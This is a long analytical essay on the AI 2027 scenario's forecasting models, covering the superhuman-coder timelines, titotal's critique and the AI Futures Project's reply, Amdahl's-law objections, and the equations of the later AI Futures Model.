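With the median inputs, the three stages take 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years, close to the simulated medians. AI therefore completes 118 years of human research in about ten months. The takeoff would last about 1.7 years if every multiplier were half as large, and about 24 years if the multiplier stayed at 5.

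Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation varied the human-only times but not the multipliers, a limitation they acknowledge. Their 80% interval for superintelligence is therefore wide but still does not account for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up.

The human-only times are no more certain. The 19-year estimate assumes that ten years' worth of research produces an AI equal to the company's median researcher and that five more produce one equal to its best, so cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so cumulative research has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34. If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the next would take 60 instead of 19.

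These assumptions imply that $r$ is about 4 when it counts doublings of AI's research ability instead of software efficiency. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the difference mainly to new abilities, meaning results that old algorithms might never reach with any amount of computation. They wanted to count these, while Davidson mostly measured how much less computation newer algorithms need to match old results. Their point is reasonable, but they admit such gains are hard to measure. If the two measures are comparable, an $r$ of 1.2 would increase the 19 human-only years to roughly 500, and that stage would take about eight calendar years instead of four months.

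Critics have also argued that the multipliers are too large. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* appeals to the rule in its title, that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could choose better experiments as well as work faster. Progress would more than double if each experiment took just as long to run but taught researchers more than twice as much. This reply requires research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, to rise far above the human level, and they assume there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement.

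### Dating the superhuman coder

The takeoff supplement starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) use two methods in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when this system will arrive. With a superhuman coder, as they define it, the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

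The time-horizon method extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten working years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but his estimate was higher because METR's test tasks are easier than real work of the same length. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months.

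Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 73 months and ends in 2031. Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the same 16 doublings take 37 months and end in 2028. Critics later attacked this kind of curve because it reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. The median in Lifland's simulation was August 2027, earlier than either calculation gives, because the simulation also included AI speeding up the research.

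The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that AI would match the best human experts on these tasks sometime in 2026. They then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, AI would need to handle the greater difficulty of real work. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

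| What AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals without automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
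| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters disagree most about work without clear feedback. Lifland guessed that an AI that can handle long projects would learn to handle vague ones fairly easily. But he noted that progress on automatically scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its practical effects were smaller than he expected.

### Speed-ups before full automation

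Both methods estimate how long the remaining progress would take at the 2024 pace, then simulate that progress happening at increasing speed. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, algorithmic progress is 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 once AI reaches the top RE-Bench level. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median multiplier was 8.5, higher than the 5 in the takeoff supplement, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

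The final value of the algorithmic multiplier has little effect on the forecast because it applies only at the end. By a rough calculation, AI takes about 28 months to close Lifland's 42.5 months of gaps if the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5 during the work, and about 30 months if it rises only to 5. How quickly the multiplier rises along the way matters more. A bug in the code made it 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87, which would shorten the same work to about 22 months. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and put its effect on the model's median at about nine months.

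Lifland had already corrected another mistake in May 2025. He told AXRP that in the original model, AI that made researchers twice as fast also doubled the rate of progress, even though the remaining discoveries are harder to find. Correcting this moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon method and 8 months later in the other. Together with some smaller changes, the correction moved Lifland's medians to February 2029 and March 2030. None of the other changes moved either median by more than about five months, so the treatment of AI's help before full automation mattered most, although the scenario's largest speed-ups all come afterwards.

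### Why the scenario was set in 2027

The forecasts published with the scenario had these medians for the superhuman coder:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | | 2032 | 2033 |

The overall judgments, which also allow for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, are all later than March 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that several team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

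The scenario is set in 2027 partly because of when the team wrote it. Lifland told AXRP that the work began in early 2024, when 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AI that broadly surpasses people. His median had moved later by publication, but changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The median can be later than the most likely year because research could run decades past that year but couldn't finish much before it. In Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps simulation, for instance, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was December 2028.

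The timelines model didn't produce the scenario's date. Lifland said that the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late and used them mainly to explain its reasoning, though the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones. An error in the timelines model makes 2027 less likely, but the team never presented the scenario as the model's central prediction.

### Grading the scenario

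Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted in AI 2027 that AI systems would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, in mid-2025. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and 82%. The OSWorld scores are only loosely comparable because the test had changed in the meantime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one.

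In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to about 70–90%. If all the scenario's dates are delayed proportionally, a pace of 65% moves the arrival of the superhuman coder from March 2027 to about March 2028, and a pace of 70–90% moves it to between May 2027 and January 2028.

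In the February grading, AI's uplift to research was advancing at only about 17% of the predicted pace, far below the average. This uplift drives the later part of the scenario. If it really lags that far behind, the acceleration predicted for 2027 will come later than the average pace implies, even if benchmark scores and revenue stay close to the scenario.

The 17% is hard to interpret, though, because the graders compared their best guess for February 2026 with their original guess for April 2025. Most of the shortfall arose because they had come to think uplift was lower all along. Suppose they originally put uplift at 1.15, expected it to reach 1.5, and then found it was 1.2. Uplift would seem to have made only 14% of the expected gain, but if the true starting value was 1.05, it made 43%. Uplift is still lower than they expected, but its growth may not be nearly as slow as the 17% suggests.

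Grading is a good test of the scenario's near-term trends in benchmarks, revenue and computing power, but a much weaker test of the feedback loop. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and AI-driven research changes those trends substantially only in 2027. A pace below 100% also doesn't refute their own forecasts. If the scenario were stretched evenly to match Lifland's median of 2030, its pace would be 34–40%, so 65% is faster than his median implied.

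Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks and still expect very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of the company Mechanize is how much they think benchmark progress reveals about progress towards human-level AI. Even if both predicted the next year's scores correctly, that wouldn't show which of them was right about automated research.

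## A critique of the AI 2027 timeline model, and the reply

In June 2025, two months after AI 2027 came out, a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The physicist worked out the timelines model's equations from its code, compared them with the data and concluded that neither theory nor evidence supported them. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, replied point by point in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives its views as of early December 2025. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and accepted a correction that would have moved the model's median about nine months later, but rejected most of the other criticism.

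In both of the model's methods, progress accelerates for two separate reasons. One is the feedback loop, in which AI helps with the research. The other would apply even if people did all the research. An AI that can manage a month-long project may need little extra skill to manage a two-month one, so each doubling of the time horizon could come sooner than the last. Only the feedback loop concerns automated research, but both bring the forecast date forward. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says the distinction confused him at first.

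### The curve that reaches infinity

In the time-horizon method, Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic a 40% chance to a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their write-up contained no equation for it, so titotal derived one. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one takes a fraction $d$ of the time of the last, then $n$ doublings take

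$$T_n = T_0\left(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}\right) = T_0\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

As $n$ grows, $d^{\,n}$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds $T_0/(1-d)$. The table gives an example in which the first doubling takes 6 months and $d$ is 0.9.

| Doublings | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling takes 90% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 39 |
| 20 | 120 | 53 |
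| 25 | 150 | 56 |
| Infinitely many | No limit | 60 |

An AI whose starting horizon is 32 times shorter needs five more doublings to reach the same target. Going from 20 doublings to 25 delays its arrival by 30 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only 3 months on the curve where each doubling takes less time than the last.

The model's own first doubling took 4.5 months, which puts the limit at 45 months. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16, an 80-fold difference in the required horizon. Reaching Lifland's threshold takes 28 months longer than reaching Jurkovic's at a constant rate (73 months against 45), but only 8 months longer on the superexponential curve (37 against 29).

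A Reddit user tested the model by starting it from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. According to titotal, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026. But the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with a constant doubling time required 36 more doublings.

The AI Futures Project replies that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. It argues that the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so an AI with a much shorter horizon would also be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. In the illustrative case, the five extra doublings would then take between 6.7 and 10.2 months each and delay the date by 42 months instead of 3. By the same logic, starting the actual model at 15 nanoseconds would add about 160 years. The reply answers the nanosecond test well, because that test combined a tiny horizon with the doubling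 time of a much more capable AI, but it doesn't make the forecast less sensitive to $T_0$ and $d$.

The original model fixed $d$ at 0.9, with no uncertainty, and titotal objected that this was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The formula confirms its influence, since the curve reaches Lifland's threshold in 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Lifland made the rate uncertain in his May 2025 update, and Lifland and Jurkovic report that the median moved by only one month. But the median is a poor test of this objection, because uncertainty in both directions can make a forecast much wider without moving its median.

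The model also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project replies that adding uncertainty would be plausible but would make little difference. The arithmetic supports this, because halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, or about five months.

The doubling time matters more. titotal objects that the forecasters estimated its current value, giving weight to a recent burst of progress, and then extended it for years. At a constant rate, Lifland's 16 doublings would take 114 months instead of 73 if each took the 7 months that METR measured over 2019–2025. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had raised its median estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

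### Do longer tasks get easier?

All these numbers depend on whether doubling times shrink as horizons grow, even without AI helping with research. In the original write-up, Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons to think they do, one of which was that companies used to hold finished models back for longer than they do now. But titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If a company finished an old model seven months before release and a new one only a month before, the real interval between them is six months longer than the release dates suggest, so progress has been slower than it looks. The team withdrew the argument.

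Another reason was that METR's horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months over the longer period. titotal answers that the recent pace rests on few data points and might reflect a one-time gain from training AI to work more independently, or a new constant rate. The AI Futures Project agrees that the recent data are weak evidence and now relies on two conceptual arguments. It says that, given these arguments, it should have assigned superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

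The first argument starts from an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. If it succeeds at least 80% of the time however long a task would take a person, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But titotal thinks an infinite horizon makes little sense, because it would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the AI Futures Project requires AI only to keep up with people at every length of task, not to do infinitely difficult things.

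Lifland supports the argument with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time a normal coder needs for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. This works only if the attempts are independent and the coders can tell when they have succeeded. Both conditions are hard to meet on a project that would take years. The AI Futures Project accepts that the horizon might be enormous but finite, which would weaken the argument.

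The second argument is that long tasks rely more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes mostly specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task. Long projects depend more on planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills may improve at many long tasks at once. titotal doubts this for language models, which learn from examples, because people have written far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

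A later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, claims that the predicted acceleration has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check. It argues that an AI can work on such tasks almost indefinitely if it can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. That would support the second argument, but only for some of the coding in AI research, because checking whether the work is good often takes an expensive experiment.

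Neither argument establishes when the curve should start to bend, and the forecast date depends heavily on this. Lifland expects substantial superexponential growth to begin only at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings from his own coding experience, his answers implied a $d$ of about 0.93 between hours and weeks and about 0.7 between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

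Suppose the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months until the horizon reached one working month, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon would take 65 months instead of 37, and it would still take 56 months if each later doubling took 30% less time. The May 2025 update did allow the acceleration to begin later, which moved the time-horizon median by five months. titotal found the delayed acceleration bizarre, but it fits the conceptual arguments better than the original curve did.

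### AI's help before full automation

The most consequential of titotal's objections concerns the research path itself. The model multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that starts near 1.1 in 2025 and rises to its value for a superhuman coder. If $x$ is the share of the remaining progress already made, the published code, with Lifland's medians, calculated the multiplier as

$$m = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x}$$

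titotal ran the formula backwards, on the grounds that 2025 was not a special year and that a sound account of AI's growing help should also describe the recent past. The multiplier fell below 1, as if AI had been holding research back. With Jurkovic's parameters, the formula implied that AI progress was now 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. Since algorithms account for only half of overall progress in the model, that is at most 15% overall, so the mismatch is even larger than it first appears.

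The AI Futures Project traced this to the coding error that also inflated the multiplier at the halfway point. Lifland had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially:

$$m = 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}$$

| Point on the path | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance backwards from the start ($x = -0.5$) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Start ($x = 0$) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
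| Halfway to a superhuman coder ($x = 0.5$) | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder ($x = 1$) | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two formulas give the same values at both ends, which is probably why nobody noticed the error. The team then checked the intended formula against six people's estimates of the multiplier for past models, and it fitted reasonably well. But the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the project, and nobody has measured the past multipliers. The check therefore shows only that the intended formula, unlike the published code, matches what the team believes about the past.

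Zvi accepts the objection but points out that a small speed-up so far is compatible with a large one soon. An AI agent may be of little use until it can work without constant supervision, and then quickly become very useful. He adds that the model has no such threshold and would need revising to represent one.

A rough calculation shows how much the error and the rest of AI's help matter in the time-horizon method. It uses Lifland's median values and leaves out the small adjustments for cost and unreleased models.

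| AI's help with research | Months to a ten-year horizon, constant doubling time | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 37 |
| Intended formula | 48 | 24 |
| Published code | 38 | 19 |

With the intended formula, AI's help with research brings the forecast date forward by 25 months if the doubling time is constant and by 13 months if it shrinks. Switching from a constant to a shrinking doubling time brings the date forward by 36 months without AI's help and by 24 months with it. In this method, the assumption about how hard long coding tasks are changes the date by about as much as the assumption about automated research, or more.

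The benchmarks-and-gaps method depends much more on automated research. titotal notes that removing AI's help from Lifland's original simulation moves the median four years later but barely changes the most likely date.

Using the intended formula also changed how well the model fits past time horizons. titotal had shown that the superexponential curve, with AI's help included, matched METR's data badly. With the code corrected, the AI Futures Project finds that this curve fits well, but the constant-rate curve now misses the three earliest data points. It admits that the good fit is due in large part to luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it. Zvi thinks the test matters little, because the superexponential curves describe an effect that everyone expects mainly in the future.

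Correcting the error caused the nine-month shift. Lifland had already made other changes in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest, worth about 13 months, allowed for research getting harder as it advances. Together, the correction and the earlier changes moved his time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Roughly 22 of the 27 months came from correcting the error and allowing for harder research, both of which changed how the model treats AI's effect on the speed of research. The AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, in significant part because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point.

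The AI Futures Project calls such corrections normal in a young field. It gives the example of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which it says had some key parameters badly wrong. Fixing them, it says, moves the model's median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. The corrected AI 2027 median lies well inside Lifland's original 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039. A reader who relied on the whole interval was not badly misled, but the original median was off by more than two years, mostly because of how the model accounted for AI speeding up research.

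### The write-up and the code

Some objections concern how the write-up describes the model. titotal found that the benchmarks-and-gaps code never uses the S-shaped curve that the write-up fits to past RE-Bench scores. Instead, each forecaster enters a range of dates for when AI will match the best human experts. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

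The AI Futures Project answers that the forecasters started from the curve and adjusted it by judgment. It points out that the write-up listed their dates, which visibly differed from the curve. titotal first called the omission a falsehood but withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table. The team agreed that the text was unclear and edited it.

Another weakness of the curve was that its ceiling was a guess. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the result implied that AI scores had almost stopped rising. Nobody in the exchange believes this, including titotal, but it shows that the level where an S-curve flattens can't be determined from data on its early part. The forecasters had assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, above the 1.5 they attributed to the best human experts, and reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only half a year. But they tried only ceilings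 above 1.5, and with a ceiling below 1.5, AI would never have matched the experts. The forecasters defend their guess, which drew on METR's estimates of the best achievable scores, but they agree that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from their next model.

A graph on the AI 2027 website drew more criticism. It showed past time horizons and a steeply rising curve, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander later shared versions of it as evidence that new AI systems were following their prediction. titotal found that the curve didn't come from the model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points.

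While preparing its reply, the AI Futures Project found that the curve didn't match its caption either. Another coding error had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The team apologised and said it should have used a trajectory from the model or labelled the curve clearly. It also notes that the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, so a graph of the real model would have made the new results look like stronger support. That may be so, but readers who compared new data with the graph were testing a curve that had never produced the forecast. The forecast dates don't depend on the graph, so this objection is only about communication.

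### Several curves through the same data

METR's data had 11 points at the time. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters and each growing faster than exponentially. Both curves fit those points almost equally well, but by 2030 one has reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

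| Story behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Reaches Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
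| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of the six. The mid-2026 dates have since passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the two fastest curves, or at least against the idea that Jurkovic's low threshold would be enough. The others remain far apart. Only the AI 2027 curve explicitly includes AI's help with research, so nearly all the spread comes from different readings of the coding trend. A forecaster who knew exactly how much AI would speed up research would still have to choose among them.

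The AI Futures Project agrees with this part of the critique and says it would have suited its own blog. Zvi also agrees, and thinks the forecasts understate the uncertainty. The remaining dispute is about how to choose a curve when the data are inconclusive. titotal sides with METR, which declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to so few points. The AI Futures Project prefers to consider conceptual arguments too, so its 45% was a judgment, and a reader who finds those arguments unconvincing has reason to use a lower number.

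### The objection from Amdahl's law

A separate objection concerns the much larger speed-ups that AI 2027 assumes after the superhuman coder. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI does 90% of research 100 times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before, research as a whole goes about 9 times faster. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, research could go at most 10 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland give multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 for the three later milestones. These are possible only if the work that AI can't speed up is at most 4%, 0.4% and 0.05% of the original total, respectively.

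Replying to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the milestones' definitions rule out a bottleneck from unautomated tasks. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at every task in AI research, including any that would otherwise hold up the rest. The follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone.

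Amdahl's law still applies to the superhuman coder, which by definition automates only the engineering. A 100-fold speedup in coding alone would give the scenario's multiplier of 5 only if coding took about 81% of research time, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure also depends on the savings they expect in experiments.

The reply also makes the milestones harder to reach if they require AI that is good at everything involved in research, because companies have to reach each one without the AI that it describes. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision. Lifland argues that coding projects lasting months are themselves vague and hard to check, so AI would automate them only a little before other kinds of difficult work. The follow-up post concludes that even a superhuman coder would be close to general human-level AI,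 so the doubt is now about when the first milestones will be reached rather than how large the later speed-ups will be.

What counts as "AI research" is also unclear. The same post mentions collecting data, writing new tests and building simulated environments for training, some of which need experts from other fields. Lifland would mostly leave data collection out of the progress multiplier and treat it separately. That keeps the definition consistent, but if data collection can't be sped up, it could still delay the next AI system.

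One commenter defended the large multipliers by imagining the opposite case, a company with few researchers, all of them mediocre and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would fall far behind, so one with much faster and better researchers should pull far ahead. This doesn't follow, because the part of the work that isn't sped up limits the total gain (Amdahl's law). If thinking and coding are half the work, slowing them down 100-fold makes a project take about 50 times as long, but speeding them up 100-fold only halves the time. Large speed-ups therefore require AI to improve the other half as well, for example by choosing experiments that teach researchers far more for the same computing power. The dispute over the compute bottleneck is about whether AI can do this, and better definitions can't settle it.

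### How much the critique changes

Zvi agrees with titotal about the faulty multiplier, the gap between finished and released models, and the lack of uncertainty in individual parameters. He also agrees that the later steps of the benchmarks-and-gaps method amount to guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet. He considers the argument about the RE-Bench ceiling nitpicking, because any ceiling well above human performance gives much the same date. He also thinks titotal holds the model to the standards of physics, which no forecast of this kind could meet, even though people still have to make decisions that depend on such forecasts.

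He concludes that the criticisms leave the scenario's basic findings intact and change only the dates. He still thinks the dates matter, because a superhuman coder arriving in 2028 would be very different from one arriving in 2029. His own median is substantially later than 2027.

Zvi also emphasizes a point that titotal mentions only briefly. In the time-horizon method, Lifland and Jurkovic set thresholds that differ by a factor of about 80, yet in the benchmarks-and-gaps method both give a median of about half a working month for the first milestone. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the two milestones are different and the later steps are supposed to cover the remaining distance. But a reader can't easily tell why they disagree so much about one threshold but agree on the other.

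If Zvi studied the model in depth, he would ask whether it should combine the two reasons for acceleration at all. METR's data come from years in which researchers were already using AI. If AI's help caused some of the recent shortening of doubling times, a model that projects the shortening forward and then adds a rising progress multiplier counts part of that effect twice. Time horizons alone can't show how large that part is.

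## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version of it

In December 2025 the team behind AI 2027 replaced its two models, one for the date of the superhuman coder and one for the takeoff after it, with a single set of equations called the AI Futures Model. It simulates a leading AI company whose computing power and staff grow along paths the modellers choose in advance. It uses these inputs to calculate how much of the research AI can do, how quickly the company's software improves, and when its AI reaches each of five milestones. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of the parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

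| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | With 5% of the company's compute, gets as much coding done as all its human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Also has research taste as good as that of a staff on which everyone matched the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one |
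| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Could automate 95% of American remote jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Could do those jobs while exceeding the best person by twice as much as the best exceeds the median professional |

The automated coder is an easier milestone to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be much faster and more numerous than the engineers it replaced. The dates for the last two milestones are the roughest because the model simulates research ability and converts it only loosely into general ability.

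Capability in the model is a single number, effective compute:

$$E = C\,S$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for training and $S$ is software efficiency. $C$ grows along a preset path regardless of what AI does, so AI can speed up progress only by raising $S$.

### Automating coding

The modellers use METR's time horizons only to work out how much effective compute an automated coder requires. One of them explains the procedure in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. They estimate how the time horizon has grown with effective compute, extend that curve to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, and read off the effective compute at that point. Lifland's median for the required horizon is 125 years of work, and Kokotajlo's is three years.

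The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effective compute grows. The modellers set the curve so that it passes 100% at the automated coder's level and its present value matches their estimate of how much AI already helps coders.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote out the remaining equations in the same discussion. Task $i$ receives $H_i$ of human labour and $A_i$ of compute for running AI coders, and $\eta_i$ is how productive that compute is. It is zero until AI can do the task and rises afterwards. Total coding labour is

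$$L_C = \left(\int_0^1 (H_i + \eta_i A_i)^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -2$$

With $\rho$ at −2, extra work on one task only slightly makes up for too little work on another. If AI can do half of the tasks in almost no time, the human coders move to the other half, each of those tasks gets twice as much labour, and total coding labour rises 2.8-fold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, total coding labour rises 32-fold.

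Coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so the model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, which reduces the 32-fold gain to 5.6-fold. The model then combines this adjusted labour with the compute available for experiments to calculate experiment throughput, $X$. It uses the same kind of production function as the economic models, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so coding labour and compute are slight complements. Even unlimited coding labour would therefore speed up research only by a finite factor. The modellers' 90% interval for that factor is 2 to 201, so the size of the compute bottleneck is very uncertain.

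### Automating research taste

A company also has to choose which experiments to run. The model multiplies throughput by the company's average research taste, $T$, and the product drives software efficiency:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta}\; T\,X$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more research each further doubling of software efficiency takes. (Its inverse corresponds to $r$ in the economic models.)

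The model assigns the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so the second researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment. AI's taste rises on this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute, and AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. Average taste therefore rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and quickly once AI makes most of the choices.

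Kwa's doubts about this part concern the extremes. He has no idea whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose research about 50 times as well as a median researcher, as the model's scale implies. The team asked 12 people about differences between human researchers, and their answers fitted the assumed scale, but those answers are not evidence about abilities far beyond the human range. He also suspects that a company's few best researchers matter more than an average reflects, since they set the direction for everyone else.

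Another commenter questioned whether taste is a general ability. On this view, taste is a feel for which experiments will be informative, and people acquire it by running experiments, but it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, AI's taste would depend on how many experiments the company can run, and a shortage of compute would slow both the experiments and the improvement in taste. The model has no such link between $X$ and $T$, so its second stage may be too fast.

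### After full automation

Once AI does all the research, more coding labour adds little, because experiment compute limits how much of it the company can use. Fast takeoffs in the simulations usually come from research taste alone. Better taste leads to better software, which improves taste further.

Let $m$ be the number of times research taste doubles whenever effective compute doubles. If throughput and training compute stay fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to $S^{\,m-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $m$ exceeds $\beta$, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of taste then takes a multiple $b$ of the time the last one took:

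$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m - 1}$$

With Lifland's median parameters, $\beta$ is about 0.315 and $m$ about 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. Taste would have to improve about 27% faster than in Lifland's median case for the acceleration to sustain itself, and 2.6 times as fast to match AI 2027. An error of 27% in $m$ would not be surprising, since the modellers infer it from how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. The doublings do get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

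A run without this acceleration can still reach superintelligence because the company keeps acquiring compute. In the median simulation, getting from an automated coder to superintelligence takes about five years.

### The forecasts of December 2025

With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. His own forecast was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it coming after 2085. His forecast was later because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about, as the previous one had, and because a shortage of training data could slow progress.

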